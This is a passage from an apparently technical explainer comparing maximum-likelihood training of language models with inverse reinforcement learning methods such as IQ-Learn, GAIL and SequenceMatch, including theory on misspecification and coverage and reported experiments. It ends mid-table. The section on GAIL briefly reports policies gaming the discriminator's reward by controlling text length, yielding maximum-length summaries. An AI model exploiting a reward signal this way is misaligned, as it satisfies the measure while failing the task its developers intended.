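These results left room for a fast algorithm with a factor such as √H, and Jiang and colleagues found one, again for two tokens. It follows the gradient of the log loss, as ordinary training does, but gives less weight to texts with extreme gradients. Down-weighting alone could leave the gradient too weak to outweigh the influence of badly fitted texts, so the algorithm adds back a small multiple, *t*, of the ordinary gradient. Let α measure how much probability the expert puts on texts that the best model badly underpredicts. The down-weighted gradient causes an error of order α/*t*, and the ordinary gradient causes one of order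 *t*Hα. At *t* = 1/√H, both are of order √H · α. For texts of 10,000 tokens, the factor is of order 100 instead of 10,000.

The factor applies only to texts to which the best model assigns less than half their true probability, and it is at most a constant times the number of parameters. In the coin example, which has one parameter, the new algorithm's error is of order 1/H, like that of the best model.

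Jiang and colleagues also prove that no fast algorithm that has to return a model from the class can, in general, achieve an error factor below order √H. Their proof uses the Label Cover problem, in which linked nodes of a network need compatible labels. They design a class of models whose parameters encode a labelling, and prompts that each test one link. If some labelling satisfies every link, the best model has an error of order 1/√H. If every labelling fails on most links, every model has an error above a fixed constant. A learner with a factor much smaller than √H could tell these cases apart, which is NP-hard.

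The restriction to models from the class matters because, as Jiang and colleagues point out, an unrestricted program could fit their hard examples by reading a single sign in the prompt. Whether fast learners without the restriction can beat √H in general remains open. The result gives developers a reason to enlarge a model class that lacks a useful feature, since a better algorithm may not make up for the lack. It does not show that training transformers on text involves anything like these hard examples.

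### The same models measured in joint KL

Xu and colleagues argue that the approximation factor grows because error is measured in squared Hellinger distance. When they instead measure both the learned model and the best model in joint KL, the factor can be as close to 1 as desired at any length, provided that the log of the ratio W is bounded.

The horizon H still affects the estimation error, which more data can remove. With parameters shared across positions, their bound on this error is of order H log |Π| / *n*, where |Π| is the number of models in the class. They prove that linear growth in H is unavoidable when each position has its own parameters, and argue that it also applies to shared parameters under misspecification. They prefer this to a horizon-dependent approximation error, because a developer can reduce the estimation error by collecting more texts but not the approximation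 error.

Reducing the estimation error can require a lot of data. For the earlier class with 1,000 parameters, log |Π| is about 11,090. If we ignore constants and assume a log ratio of at most 1 per token, a million texts of 10,000 tokens each give an estimation error of about 111. Pinsker's inequality becomes informative only when the joint KL is below 2, which would take more than 55 million texts.

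| | Squared Hellinger distance | Joint KL |
|---|---|---|
| Most that prompts of probability ϱ can add | 2ϱ | Order ϱH, if token ratios are bounded |
| Approximation factor of maximum likelihood | Can grow in proportion to H | Close to 1 at any length |
| Estimation error with shared parameters | Does not grow with H | Grows in proportion to H |
| Limit on the loss of a score between 0 and 1 | The distance before squaring | Square root of half the KL |
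| Better model in the coin example | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |

A factor close to 1 does not guarantee good text. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood finds the model with the lowest joint KL by definition, but that model may produce worse text than another in the class. In the coin example, the lowest joint KL in the class is 0.438, so Pinsker's inequality allows a loss of up to 0.47 on a score between 0 and 1. The model that attains this KL can actually lose up to 0.197. The model at θ = 0 has a higher joint KL, and therefore a weaker guarantee, but it can lose at most 0.0001.

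Xu and colleagues explain the growth in the Hellinger factor by noting that KL splits exactly into token-level terms, whereas the squared Hellinger distance does so only approximately. This explains why some proofs lose a factor of H when they add up errors token by token, but it does not explain the coin example, where the distance between the distributions over whole texts can be computed directly. Using a different measure of error changes neither the fitted model nor the 25 extra ones in its answers.

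Total variation is the most direct measure of the quality of a single generated text, and squared Hellinger distance tracks it more closely than joint KL does. Joint KL is the natural choice when the probabilities themselves matter, as in data compression, where an improbable text takes many bits to store.

Neither approach is very informative if even the best model is far from the expert. Suppose a model's next-token distribution differs from a human writer's by a squared Hellinger distance of only 0.01 after every prefix. Over 1,000 tokens, the squared distance between the distributions over whole texts is 1.99, almost the maximum of 2, so a bound that multiplies it by any factor above 1 gives no information. Rohatgi and colleagues themselves question whether this notion of misspecification is meaningful for pretraining. Their results are easier to apply to short or highly constrained outputs,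 for which a nearly perfect model may exist.

### Coverage and later reinforcement learning

A pretrained model is often only a starting point. Developers may sample many answers from it and keep the best, or use reinforcement learning to make good answers more frequent. For these uses, a model has to produce good answers often enough for someone to find them. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure this with the coverage profile:

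$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(P\,\|\,Q)=\Pr_{y\sim P}\left[\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\ge N\right]$$

This is the share of the expert's texts to which the model gives at most 1/N of the expert's probability, so lower values are better. Each text counts at most once, however improbable the model makes it.

In the coin example, the coverage profile at N = 2 is 0.0001 for θ = 0 and about 0.13 for θ = 1. At N = 10, it is about 0.0001 for both. The fitted model writes worse single texts, but ten attempts make up for nearly all of the difference. On the test that allows at most 5,012 ones, the fitted model passes 40% of the time with one attempt. With ten attempts and a checker that can pick out a passing text, it passes 99.4% of the time.

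Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the profile at some level M is at most one half, then sampling 2M log(1/ε) answers and keeping the best gives an average score within Cov<sub>M</sub> + ε of the expert's. For M = 10 and ε = 0.01, that takes 93 samples. Conversely, for any number of samples N, there is a task on which the model falls short of the expert by at least half of Cov<sub>2N</sub>.

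The joint KL also bounds the coverage profile, but too loosely to be useful for long texts. Under this bound, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most ε would need about e<sup>KL/ε</sup> samples, or 485 million for a joint KL of 2 and a shortfall of 0.1. Chen and colleagues obtain a much better bound for maximum likelihood, with no explicit dependence on length, when some model in the class is exactly right. If a candidate gives a training text at most 1/N of the expert's probability, its log-likelihood on that text is at least log N below the expert's. Maximum likelihood is therefore unlikely to select a candidate with many such texts, and the larger N is, the fewer the selected candidate can have.

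They tested this by training small transformers to find paths through graphs. About 6% of the graphs followed rules that the models could not learn from the available data. As paths grew from 8 to 24 intermediate steps, the final joint KL rose in proportion to length, while the coverage profile at N = 16 stayed about the same. The hard graphs accounted for most of the KL but had little effect on the coverage profile.

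Chen and colleagues show that training autoregressive linear models with a single pass of stochastic gradient descent can reintroduce a dependence on length, so that coverage worsens with H even when an exact model exists. The gradient on some prompts grows with the length of the text, which forces a small learning rate and slows learning on other prompts. Rescaling each batch's gradient by the gradient's size removes this dependence.

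Under misspecification, further training can damage coverage while the loss keeps improving. In another path-finding experiment, each graph had four valid paths, and the expert chose one by following one rule in 90% of graphs and the opposite rule in the other 10%. The rule depended on a property of the whole graph that was too difficult for the transformer to detect during fine-tuning. The joint KL fell throughout training, but coverage was best partway through and then worsened as the model concentrated on the majority rule. Every batch contained newly generated graphs, so repeated training on the same examples cannot explain the decline.

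Suppose, as a simplification, that two models can follow either rule but cannot determine which one applies. One follows the more common rule 90% of the time, which minimises the log loss, and the other follows each rule half the time.

| | Majority rule 90% of the time | Each rule 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Joint KL | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Finds the expert's path in 1 sample | 82% | 50% |
| Finds it in 8 samples | 96% | 99.6% |
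| Finds it in 12 samples | 97% | 99.98% |

The model with the lower loss is much better for a user who wants one answer, but the other model is a better starting point for a method that can check many answers. A developer who plans to use reinforcement learning may therefore want an earlier checkpoint than the one with the lowest cross-entropy.

To find such a checkpoint, Chen and colleagues propose a tournament between saved models. They compare each model with every rival by counting the held-out texts to which the rival gives at least N times as much probability. They then select the model whose largest count is the smallest. Like the ρ-estimator, the tournament limits the influence of any one text, and its guarantee does not require an exactly correct model. In the path-finding experiment, it chose checkpoints that succeeded more often over several samples than the checkpoint with the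 lowest KL. The theorems cover sampling and selection. For reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which training failed without adequate coverage, but the minimum coverage it needs is still unknown.

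## How inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from text

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain the expert's choices. It can improve on likelihood training only if this search adds something that the choices alone do not provide.

### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They characterised all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. There are always many, including a reward of zero for every action, which makes every policy optimal.

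To narrow the choice, an algorithm needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a person's preferences lead to actions. AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) lists three standard ones: optimality, Boltzmann rationality (better actions are more probable) and causal entropy maximisation. Strict optimality gives a writer no reason to vary the wording, so work on language models mostly uses the entropy model, in which the expert maximises

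$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\Big(r(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\,\mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big)\right]$$

Here *r* is the reward for writing token *a* after prefix *s*, and γ is the discount. The entropy, 𝓗, is largest when all tokens are equally likely, and λ sets how much the expert values entropy. When λ is above zero, each reward has exactly one optimal policy, and that policy gives every token a nonzero probability.

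The reverse does not hold. Each policy is still optimal for many rewards, and the soft value shows which ones.

### Soft values

The soft value of a prefix, *v*(*s*), is the most that a policy can expect to collect from that prefix onwards, counting both rewards and entropy bonuses. Let *s*′ be the prefix after token *a* has been added, and let *q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ*v*(*s*′) be the value of writing that token. The optimal policy and the soft value are then

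$$\pi(a\mid s)=\exp\left(\frac{q(s,a)-v(s)}{\lambda}\right),\qquad v(s)=\lambda\log\sum_{a}\exp\left(\frac{q(s,a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

Taking the logarithm of the first formula and substituting for *q* gives the identity on which the rest of the theory depends:

$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\,v(s')$$

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that *v* can be any function. For any choice of prefix values, this formula gives a reward under which the policy is optimal and has those values.

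For the weather forecaster, take λ = γ = 1 and let the value of a finished text be zero. If every other value is also zero, the reward for each token is its log-probability, which is −0.69 for "heavy" and −1.61 for "snow" after it. If the value of "heavy" is 1 instead, the reward for "heavy" falls to −1.69 and the reward for "snow" rises to −0.61. Both sets of rewards explain the same forecaster and differ only in when the forecaster receives the reward.

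In this example, the total for "heavy snow" is −2.30 under both rewards, which is the logarithm of its probability, 0.1. This is a general fact about text. With γ = 1 and a value of zero at the end, adding up the identity over all the tokens of a text cancels every value except the first:

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_{h-1},y_h)=\lambda\log P(y\mid x)+v(x)$$

For a given prompt, *v*(*x*) is constant, so texts with a higher total reward are more probable. Specifically, the probability of a text is proportional to exp(total reward/λ). Cao and colleagues describe maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which dates back to 2008 work by Ziebart and others, as starting from a law of this kind.

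If the form of the reward is unrestricted, fitting a reward to the demonstrations by maximum likelihood yields the same policy as ordinary likelihood training, because every policy is optimal for some reward. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) first estimate the policy by penalised maximum likelihood and then compute a reward from it. Many rewards fit that policy, so they select one by least squares, and they present this choice as a convention, not as a way to recover the expert's true reward.

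Cao and colleagues show that an observer can recover an expert's reward up to a constant if the same expert acts under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. For example, a robot might be filmed on ice and on gravel. Text doesn't provide this variation in environment, because each new token is always appended to the existing text.

A practical method has to add something else, such as a limit on the reward, a different divergence or the model's own rollouts.

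### What the choice of divergence changes

Modern methods usually start from the goal of matching the learner's state-action distribution, μ<sup>π</sup>, to the expert's, μ\*. The learner solves

$$\min_{\pi}\; D_f(\mu^{\pi}\,\|\,\mu^{*})-\lambda H(\pi),\qquad D_f(\mu^{\pi}\,\|\,\mu^{*})=\mathbb{E}_{\mu^{*}}\left[f\left(\frac{\mu^{\pi}}{\mu^{*}}\right)\right]$$

*H*(π) is the entropy of π averaged over the prefixes the learner reaches. The function *f* is convex and equals zero at 1, so the divergence is zero when the two distributions agree. Setting *f*(*t*) = −log *t* gives the forward KL, for which matching states in ordinary text adds nothing to the likelihood objective. Setting *f*(*t*) = (*t* − 1)² gives the Pearson χ² divergence.

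The expert's probabilities are unknown, but convex analysis supplies an equivalent form that needs only samples. With the convex conjugate *f*<sup>c</sup>(*u*), defined as the largest value of *ut* − *f*(*t*) over all *t*, the divergence is

$$D_f(\mu^{\pi}\,\|\,\mu^{*})=\max_{r}\Big\{-\mathbb{E}_{\mu^{*}}\big[f^{c}(-r(s,a))\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\mu^{\pi}}\big[r(s,a)\big]\Big\}$$

The function *r* that attains the maximum acts as a reward. It is high where the expert writes a token more often than the learner does, and low where the learner writes it more often. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, interpret such rewards as dual variables for the constraint that the two distributions match.

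*IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) lists the best reward for each of several divergences as a function of the two frequencies. Its formulas give the following rewards for a single token.

| How often the learner writes the token after this prefix, relative to the expert | Forward KL | Jensen–Shannon | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100,000 as often | 100,000 | 10.8 | 2.0 |
| 1/10 as often | 10 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
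| Equally often | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 times as often | 0.01 | −0.68 | −198 |

Under the forward KL, a token that the learner writes far too rarely gets a very large reward, while one that it writes a hundred times too often gets only a small penalty. The χ² divergence reverses this. Its reward for underused tokens never exceeds 2, but its penalty for overused ones has no limit, and the divergence is infinite if the learner ever writes something the expert never would. The Jensen–Shannon divergence gives mild rewards and mild penalties.

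Garg and colleagues compared divergences on LunarLander, a simulated landing task, with a single demonstration and ten random seeds. The Jensen–Shannon, Hellinger and χ² versions performed about equally well, and the KL version did worse. But when they rewrote the reverse KL in a mathematically equivalent form, the landings improved noticeably. At least some of the KL's weakness in this task therefore came from how they wrote the training objective, not from the divergence itself.

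### The adversarial family

Substituting the sample-based form into the objective gives a contest between a policy and a reward:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{r}\Big\{-\mathbb{E}_{\mu^{*}}\big[f^{c}(-r)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\mu^{\pi}}\big[r-\lambda\log\pi\big]\Big\}$$

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the method of Ho and Ermon, solves this for the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With that choice, finding the best reward is the same as training a classifier, called the discriminator, to tell the learner's behaviour from the expert's. Let *D*(*s*, *a*) be the discriminator's probability that the learner wrote token *a* after prefix *s*. Training repeats three steps:

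1. Generate rollouts from the current policy.
2. Train the discriminator to separate the rollouts from the demonstrations.
3. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning, with −log *D*(*s*, *a*) as the reward.

In the earlier example, the model gives "snow" a probability of only 0.02 after "heavy". An ideal discriminator outputs 0.01/(0.01 + 0.1), or 0.09, for "snow" in that position, so the reward is 2.40. The reward is 0.60 for "rain" after "heavy" and 0.69 for every other token. Reinforcement learning therefore makes "snow" more likely after "heavy", as likelihood training would.

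It also changes the first token, as training under the reverse KL would. This learner's expected further reward is only 0.63 after "heavy", because it nearly always writes "rain" next, compared with 0.69 after "light". The update therefore shifts a little probability from "heavy" to "light" until the learner has corrected its predictions.

Rollouts also reveal mistakes that no demonstration contains. If the learner sometimes opens with "severe", which the forecaster never uses, the discriminator can recognise every such text as the learner's and give it a reward near zero. This teaches the learner to avoid "severe", but not how best to continue once it has written the word, because an ideal discriminator gives the same reward to "severe rain" as to "severe" followed by gibberish. Only a discriminator that generalises imperfectly, and scores "severe rain" as more like a real forecast, would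 give the sensible ending a higher reward.

This approach requires a great deal of generation. On simulated control tasks, Ho and Ermon needed about as much interaction with the environment as training the expert policies on the true reward had required. They limited how much each update could change the policy so that noisy estimates wouldn't make it worse, and suggested starting from a cloned policy to save time.

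### How IQ-Learn removes the contest

IQ-Learn (inverse soft Q-learning), introduced by Garg and colleagues, avoids training a policy and a reward against each other. The method works for many divergences, and Wulfmeier and colleagues rederive it in a form that shows its link to likelihood. The derivation has four steps.

The first step swaps the minimum and the maximum, which the problem's convexity allows. For a fixed reward, the policy then maximises the average of *r* − λ log π over its own behaviour, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with an entropy bonus.

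The second step uses the soft value identity, in which *r* − λ log π equals *v*(*s*) − γ*v*(*s*′) at every token for the policy that solves this problem. The average can therefore be written using only the value function *v*.

The third step makes the rollouts unnecessary. Along any text, the discounted sum of these differences collapses:

$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{h}\big(v(s_h)-\gamma\,v(s_{h+1})\big)=v(s_0)-\gamma^{H}v(s_H)$$

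If the value after the end of a text is zero, the right-hand side equals the value of the prompt, regardless of the text that follows. The sum is the same whether the expert or the learner wrote the text, so the demonstrations can replace the rollouts.

In the last step, the reward itself disappears. The identity expresses *r* through *v* and π, and every reward corresponds to exactly one such pair, so the learner can search over values and policies directly. What remains is

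$$\min_{v,\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu^{*}}\Big[f^{c}(-r)+r-\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)\Big],\qquad r=v(s)+\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma\,v(s')$$

The last term in the brackets is the log loss, multiplied by λ. The other two form a penalty on the inferred reward, and the choice of divergence determines its shape. For χ², the conjugate is *u* + *u*²/4, and the penalty is simply *r*²/4. (Wulfmeier and colleagues print this conjugate with a minus sign, but only the plus sign leads to their final formula.)

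Garg and colleagues illustrate the benefit in control with a small 100-step problem. Half the time, the learner randomly lands in a state that the single demonstration never visits. Behaviour cloning has no data for that state and scores 54 out of 100. An interactive version of IQ-Learn scores 100 because it learns from the environment that one action leads back to a state the expert visited. No token leads from an unfamiliar prefix back to a familiar one, so this advantage does not apply to ordinary text.

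The version that uses only demonstrations is also limited because its loss never includes a prefix that begins with "severe". It therefore does no more than likelihood training to determine how the model continues such a prefix.

### Likelihood with a temporal-difference penalty

Dividing the χ² objective by λ and measuring values in units of λ gives the formula that Wulfmeier and colleagues train with:

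$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu^{*}}\Big[\lambda\big(v(s)+\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma\,v(s')\big)^{2}-\log\pi(a\mid s)\Big]$$

The average is over the demonstrations, where *s* is a prefix from the data, *a* is the token that follows it, and *s*′ is *s* with *a* appended. The second term is the usual log loss. The squared expression is a temporal difference, which compares the value predicted before a step with the value predicted after it. The coefficient λ absorbs a factor of ¼. When λ = 0, the squared term disappears and the method becomes ordinary next-token maximum likelihood.

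The values need no separate network. Before a language model outputs probabilities, it computes a score called a logit for each token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Wulfmeier and colleagues treat the logits as *q*. The value of a prefix is then the logarithm of the summed exponentials of its logits, and the logit of a token equals *v*(*s*) + log π(*a* | *s*). The squared term therefore has a simple meaning:

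$$\big(q(s,a)-\gamma\,v(s')\big)^{2}$$

The logit of the token that the expert wrote should equal the discounted value of the prefix it leads to.

Ordinary training leaves the level of the logits free, since adding 5 to all the logits after a prefix changes no probability. *Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better If You Treat It as an Energy-Based One* (2022) uses this freedom to define a score for sequences inside an autoregressive model. Here, the penalty makes the loss depend on the level. Suppose the logits for "heavy" and "light" are both 1, and after "heavy" the logits are 1 for "rain" and −0.39 for "snow", which give the forecaster's probabilities. The value of "heavy" is 1.22, so with γ = 1 the squared terms for "heavy snow" are (1 − 1.22)² = 0.05 and (−0.39 − 0)² = 0.15. With λ = 0.1, the total loss is 2.32, compared with a log loss of 2.30. If all the logits after "heavy"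 were 5 higher, the log loss would still be 2.30, but the total would be 7.16.

One training run goes as follows:

1. Start from a pretrained model and train it briefly with the log loss alone.
2. Take a batch of prompts with their demonstrated responses, and compute the logits at every position under teacher forcing.
3. Compute each prefix's value from its logits, with zero for the value after the end-of-sequence token.
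4. Add the log loss and λ times the squared term for each token, and update the parameters to reduce the sum.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 without generating any text.

The trained model generates text in the usual way. In an online variant, Wulfmeier and colleagues also apply the squared term to the model's own rollouts, while the log loss still uses only the demonstrations.

### What the penalty changes in a two-token text

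The penalty could easily have had no effect at all. Every prefix longer than the prompt follows exactly one shorter prefix, so a sufficiently flexible model can choose the values one after another. Given any policy and any value for the prompt, it can set

$$v(s')=\frac{v(s)+\log\pi(a\mid s)}{\gamma}$$

and the squared term is zero at every token, however bad the policy is. In a control problem where several paths lead to the same state, this usually fails, because the state would need several values at once.

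In text, only the value assigned to the end of a sequence can prevent this. In their appendix, Wulfmeier and colleagues say they set the value of terminal states to zero. They also report that learning these values, as Cundy and Ermon do, did not improve performance in their setting.

With γ = 1 and an end value of zero, the expressions inside the squares add up to *v*(*x*) + log Q(*y* | *x*) over a whole text, where Q is the model's distribution. They can therefore all be zero only if every demonstrated text for a prompt has the same probability, so the penalty pushes the demonstrated texts towards equal probability. This is consistent with the penalty's origin. Each expression is an inferred reward, and an expert with no reward would care only about variety.

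The forecaster example shows how strong the pull is. With unlimited data, γ = 1 and an unrestricted model, minimising the objective gives these probabilities.

| Text | Forecaster (λ = 0) | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "heavy rain" | 40.0% | 37.8% | 33.0% | 30.4% |
| "heavy snow" | 10.0% | 11.8% | 15.7% | 18.0% |
| "light rain" | 25.0% | 25.2% | 25.6% | 25.8% |
| "light snow" | 25.0% | 25.2% | 25.6% | 25.8% |

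In this ideal setting, any λ above zero makes the model imitate the forecaster less accurately. Its texts become more varied than the forecaster's, which a user may prefer.

A bonus for the entropy of each separate token would also flatten the distribution, but differently. Suppose a second forecaster opens with "heavy" or "light" equally often, follows "heavy" with "rain" or "snow" equally often, and always writes "rain" after "light". A bonus for the entropy of the first token would leave "heavy" at 50%, where that entropy is already highest. With λ = 0.5, the squared term raises it to about 56%, because "heavy" leads to two different texts and "light" to only one. The squared term therefore makes the probability of the first token depend on what can follow it, which the log loss does not do. But this dependence reflects only the variety of possible continuations, not which texts are better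 or where the model will make mistakes.

### What depends on shared parameters

Many fine-tuning datasets contain only one response to each prompt. In that case, the penalty has no effect on a fully flexible model, even with a fixed end value. The model can set the value of each prefix to minus the log-probability of the rest of the response, which makes every squared term zero.

A real network's values are more constrained, because the same parameters produce the logits for every prefix and the network must compute each value before it receives the rest of the response. Nearly identical prompts will have nearly identical values, so the penalty treats their responses somewhat like two responses to one prompt. This discourages the network from memorising one response while the other stays improbable, which could reduce overfitting.

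In long texts, the effect must be weak if it comes from the end value alone. Suppose the value of a prompt is 40, but the response has a log-probability of −20, so the total mismatch is 20. Over 100 tokens, the penalty is smallest when the mismatch is spread evenly, at 0.2 per token. The squared terms then sum to 4, which adds 0.4 to the loss when λ = 0.1. Raising the log-probability of the response by 1 would lower the log loss by 1 and increase the penalty by about 0.04. The effect could be larger only if the network could not adjust the values between the prompt and the end, which again depends on its shared parameters.

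Such a network might benefit in at least two ways. To make a token's logit agree with the value of the next prefix, it has to estimate how predictable the rest of the text will be, and learning to do this may improve the features it uses for other predictions. The penalty may instead just keep the logits small, which makes the model less confident. Setting γ to zero would help separate these explanations, because the squared term then becomes *q*(*s*, *a*)², which penalizes the size of the logit regardless of the next prefix. Garg and colleagues tried this on CartPole, a simulated balancing task, and training became unstable. But CartPole, unlike text, has states that a policy can return to, so the test needs repeating on text.

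## Experiments with inverse reinforcement learning on language models

Researchers first applied inverse reinforcement learning to text through adversarial training, in which a discriminator supplies the reward. The early versions performed worse than maximum likelihood once researchers compared them fairly, but several later methods have outperformed it.

### Adversarial training and the temperature test

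Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, trained a recurrent network this way. Because their discriminator could score only complete texts, they valued each token in an unfinished text by having the generator complete it several times and averaging the scores. For an exact test, they used a randomly initialised network as the expert, trained the learner on 10,000 of its 20-token sequences, and computed the expert's average log loss on the learner's output. The loss was 8.74 for SeqGAN and 9.04 for maximum likelihood, where lower is better. Seventy specialists in Chinese poetry took SeqGAN's poems for human work 54% of the time, compared with 42% for maximum likelihood and 60% for real poems.

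The log-loss measure ignores diversity, so a program that repeats one probable sequence does very well on it. Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues demonstrated this in *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018) by lowering the sampling temperature, which concentrates probability on the most likely tokens. At a temperature of 0.4, a likelihood model's log-loss fell from 9.40 to 5.50 without retraining, while the best published adversarial result they listed was 6.91. At a temperature near zero, the log-loss fell to 4.58, but the model then wrote the same sequence every time.

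Caccia and colleagues therefore sampled each model at many temperatures and plotted quality against diversity. Maximum likelihood beat every adversarial method that used reinforcement learning, at every level of diversity, although they gave it only a sixth as many hyperparameter trials as their own adversarial model. They concluded that exposure bias mattered less than the difficulty of adversarial training. The experiment shows that adversarial training did more harm than good, but a more stable method might still benefit from removing exposure bias. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019), which introduced ScratchGAN, reports that ScratchGAN did slightly better than maximum likelihood on one measure across temperatures, but that the likelihood model's samples appeared more diverse on another.

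Wu, Li and Yu (2020) tried again with pretrained networks in *TextGAIL*. The generator was a 117-million-parameter GPT-2. The discriminator was RoBERTa, a network of similar size built for analysing text, which compared each generated text with a human text for the same prompt. To stabilise training, they gave the generator human texts with a fixed reward, which they liken to mixing in a likelihood loss. Raters compared the generator's texts with those of a GPT-2 fine-tuned by maximum likelihood, making 500 judgements per task.

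| Task | Average length | Preferred TextGAIL | Preferred likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences using given concepts | 11 | 59.6% | 34.6% |
| Story endings | 11 | 60.5% | 23.4% |
| Image captions, no prompt | 11 | 31.2% | 27.6% |
| News, no prompt | 27 | 44.2% | 44.2% |

Only the differences on the two tasks with prompts are statistically significant. Wu and colleagues say that TextGAIL reduces exposure bias, but exposure bias should do the most harm in long texts, and these gains came in very short ones. They also suggest that the discriminator works better when it is given a prompt, which fits these results better. RoBERTa's pretraining may have helped too, since it gave TextGAIL a source of knowledge that the likelihood baseline lacked.

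### A new divergence and a backspace key

Cundy and Ermon changed both the divergence and the actions available to the model. Their method, SequenceMatch, keeps the χ² divergence finite by comparing the data with an equal mixture of the data and the model's own text. The mixture gives every text at least half the probability that the data give it, so the divergence cannot exceed 1. In practice, the training loss applies a squared temporal-difference penalty to the model's rollouts as well as to the demonstrations. To save computation, they store 1,000 rollouts and use each about eight times, so the rollouts are slightly out of date.

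The backspace action deletes the last token. Human text contains no examples of it, so a random token followed by a backspace is inserted at a few places in the training texts.

Cundy and Ermon fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on addition and subtraction in various number bases, using only 5,000 training questions. SequenceMatch answered more of the 200 test questions correctly than maximum likelihood did. The gain was small when the training texts contained no inserted errors, because the model then had no examples of backspacing. When the inserted errors were plausible digits, ordinary cloning on the same noisy texts also improved, so part of the benefit came from data augmentation. Cundy and Ermon also gave the trained model answers that began with wrong digits. In all four published examples, the model deleted the wrong digits but did not always reach the right answer.

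In a second experiment, the model continued web pages for 256 tokens. The main measure was MAUVE, which compares the distribution of generated texts with that of human texts and has a maximum of 1.

| Training | MAUVE | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.85 | 6.99 |
| Maximum likelihood with backspace | 0.84 | 7.02 |
| Maximum likelihood with a penalty on repetition | 0.89 | 7.10 |
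| SequenceMatch | 0.91 | 7.13 |

Adding only the backspace did not help, so the improvement required the new loss. The table does not include a model trained with the new loss but no backspace. That comparison matters because matching visited states can add information once the model has a backspace. The error margins of 0.02 to 0.03 on MAUVE cover only variation from sampling texts, not differences between training runs.

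### Accuracy and diversity at Google DeepMind

Wulfmeier and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing maximum likelihood against GAIL and the offline form of IQ-Learn, which adds the temporal-difference penalty to the log loss and needs no rollouts. They fine-tuned three T5 models, with 250 million to 3 billion parameters, and the small Gecko version of PaLM 2. The tasks were school mathematics problems (GSM8K), one-sentence summaries of news articles (XSUM), summaries of online posts (TLDR) and translation from English to German (WMT22).

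The T5 experiments measured diversity with Self-BLEU, which scores how closely a model's outputs resemble one another. Inverse reinforcement learning slightly improved task scores, most clearly in mathematics, and IQ-Learn improved diversity by a larger amount. A likelihood model with an entropy bonus for each token did not achieve the same combination of task performance and diversity. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell sharply as the bonus grew, and on XSUM a bonus of 0.1 severely degraded the larger models.

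The PaLM 2 experiments varied the sampling temperature, as Caccia and colleagues had recommended. IQ-Learn reached higher scores than maximum likelihood on all three tasks tested, mainly at low temperatures, so it offers some benefit to a user who wants the single best answer. At lower accuracy, maximum likelihood sometimes offered an equally good or better combination of accuracy and diversity.

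On the smallest subsets of XSUM, the likelihood model's summaries got worse as training continued, which is a sign of overfitting, and adding an entropy bonus did not prevent this. IQ-Learn's summaries did not get worse. On GSM8K, IQ-Learn outperformed the likelihood model at every dataset size. Wulfmeier and colleagues report larger gains from IQ-Learn on small datasets and on tasks with longer answers, and they connect this to compounding error. But these tasks also differ in other ways, such as whether they require arithmetic, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of answer length.

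### The trouble with GAIL and the price of rollouts

GAIL was much harder to train. With T5, it had to start from a model already fine-tuned by maximum likelihood, and with PaLM 2 it was very difficult to stabilise. Part of the trouble comes from the end-of-sequence token, which lets a policy control the length of its text. The policy can avoid negative rewards from the discriminator by stopping at once, or collect more positive rewards by continuing. On XSUM, models trained with GAIL often produced summaries of the maximum permitted length until Wulfmeier and colleagues added a likelihood loss.

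It was also expensive. They timed one update of each method, in milliseconds, and separately the sampling of one batch of rollouts.

| | T5-base | T5-large | T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood update | 189 | 422 | 1,031 |
| IQ-Learn update | 196 | 606 | 1,355 |
| GAIL update | 451 | 1,064 | 1,410 |
| Sampling | 443 | 1,345 | 1,823 |

Offline IQ-Learn takes 4% more computation than maximum likelihood for the smallest model and 31% more for the largest. If new rollouts were sampled before every update, IQ-Learn would take 3.4 times as much computation as maximum likelihood on T5-base, and GAIL would take 4.7 times as much.

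When Wulfmeier and colleagues applied IQ-Learn's penalty to T5-base's own rollouts as well, the model's GSM8K score barely changed, although its answers became considerably more diverse. Translation scores also barely changed. With the penalty's weight, λ, at 0.1, the test score was 34.51 BLEU without rollouts, 34.56 with a 10% share of rollouts and 34.54 with 20%.

They explain this with a small navigation problem in which an agent sometimes slips off its path. Online IQ-Learn succeeded over 11% more often than offline IQ-Learn when the agent could return to the path, but the two performed about equally well when it could not. Generating text without a backspace resembles the second case.

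### How much the inferred rewards reveal

IQ-Learn also produces a reward for each token, which developers could reuse in later training if higher rewards went with better answers. Wulfmeier and colleagues had models answer the validation prompts, summed the inferred rewards over each answer, and computed the rank correlation between the totals and task scores. They used the rewards from the version trained partly on rollouts, which gave more consistent correlations.

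| Task and score | IQ-Learn | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| TLDR, words shared with the reference summary | 0.64 | −0.05 |
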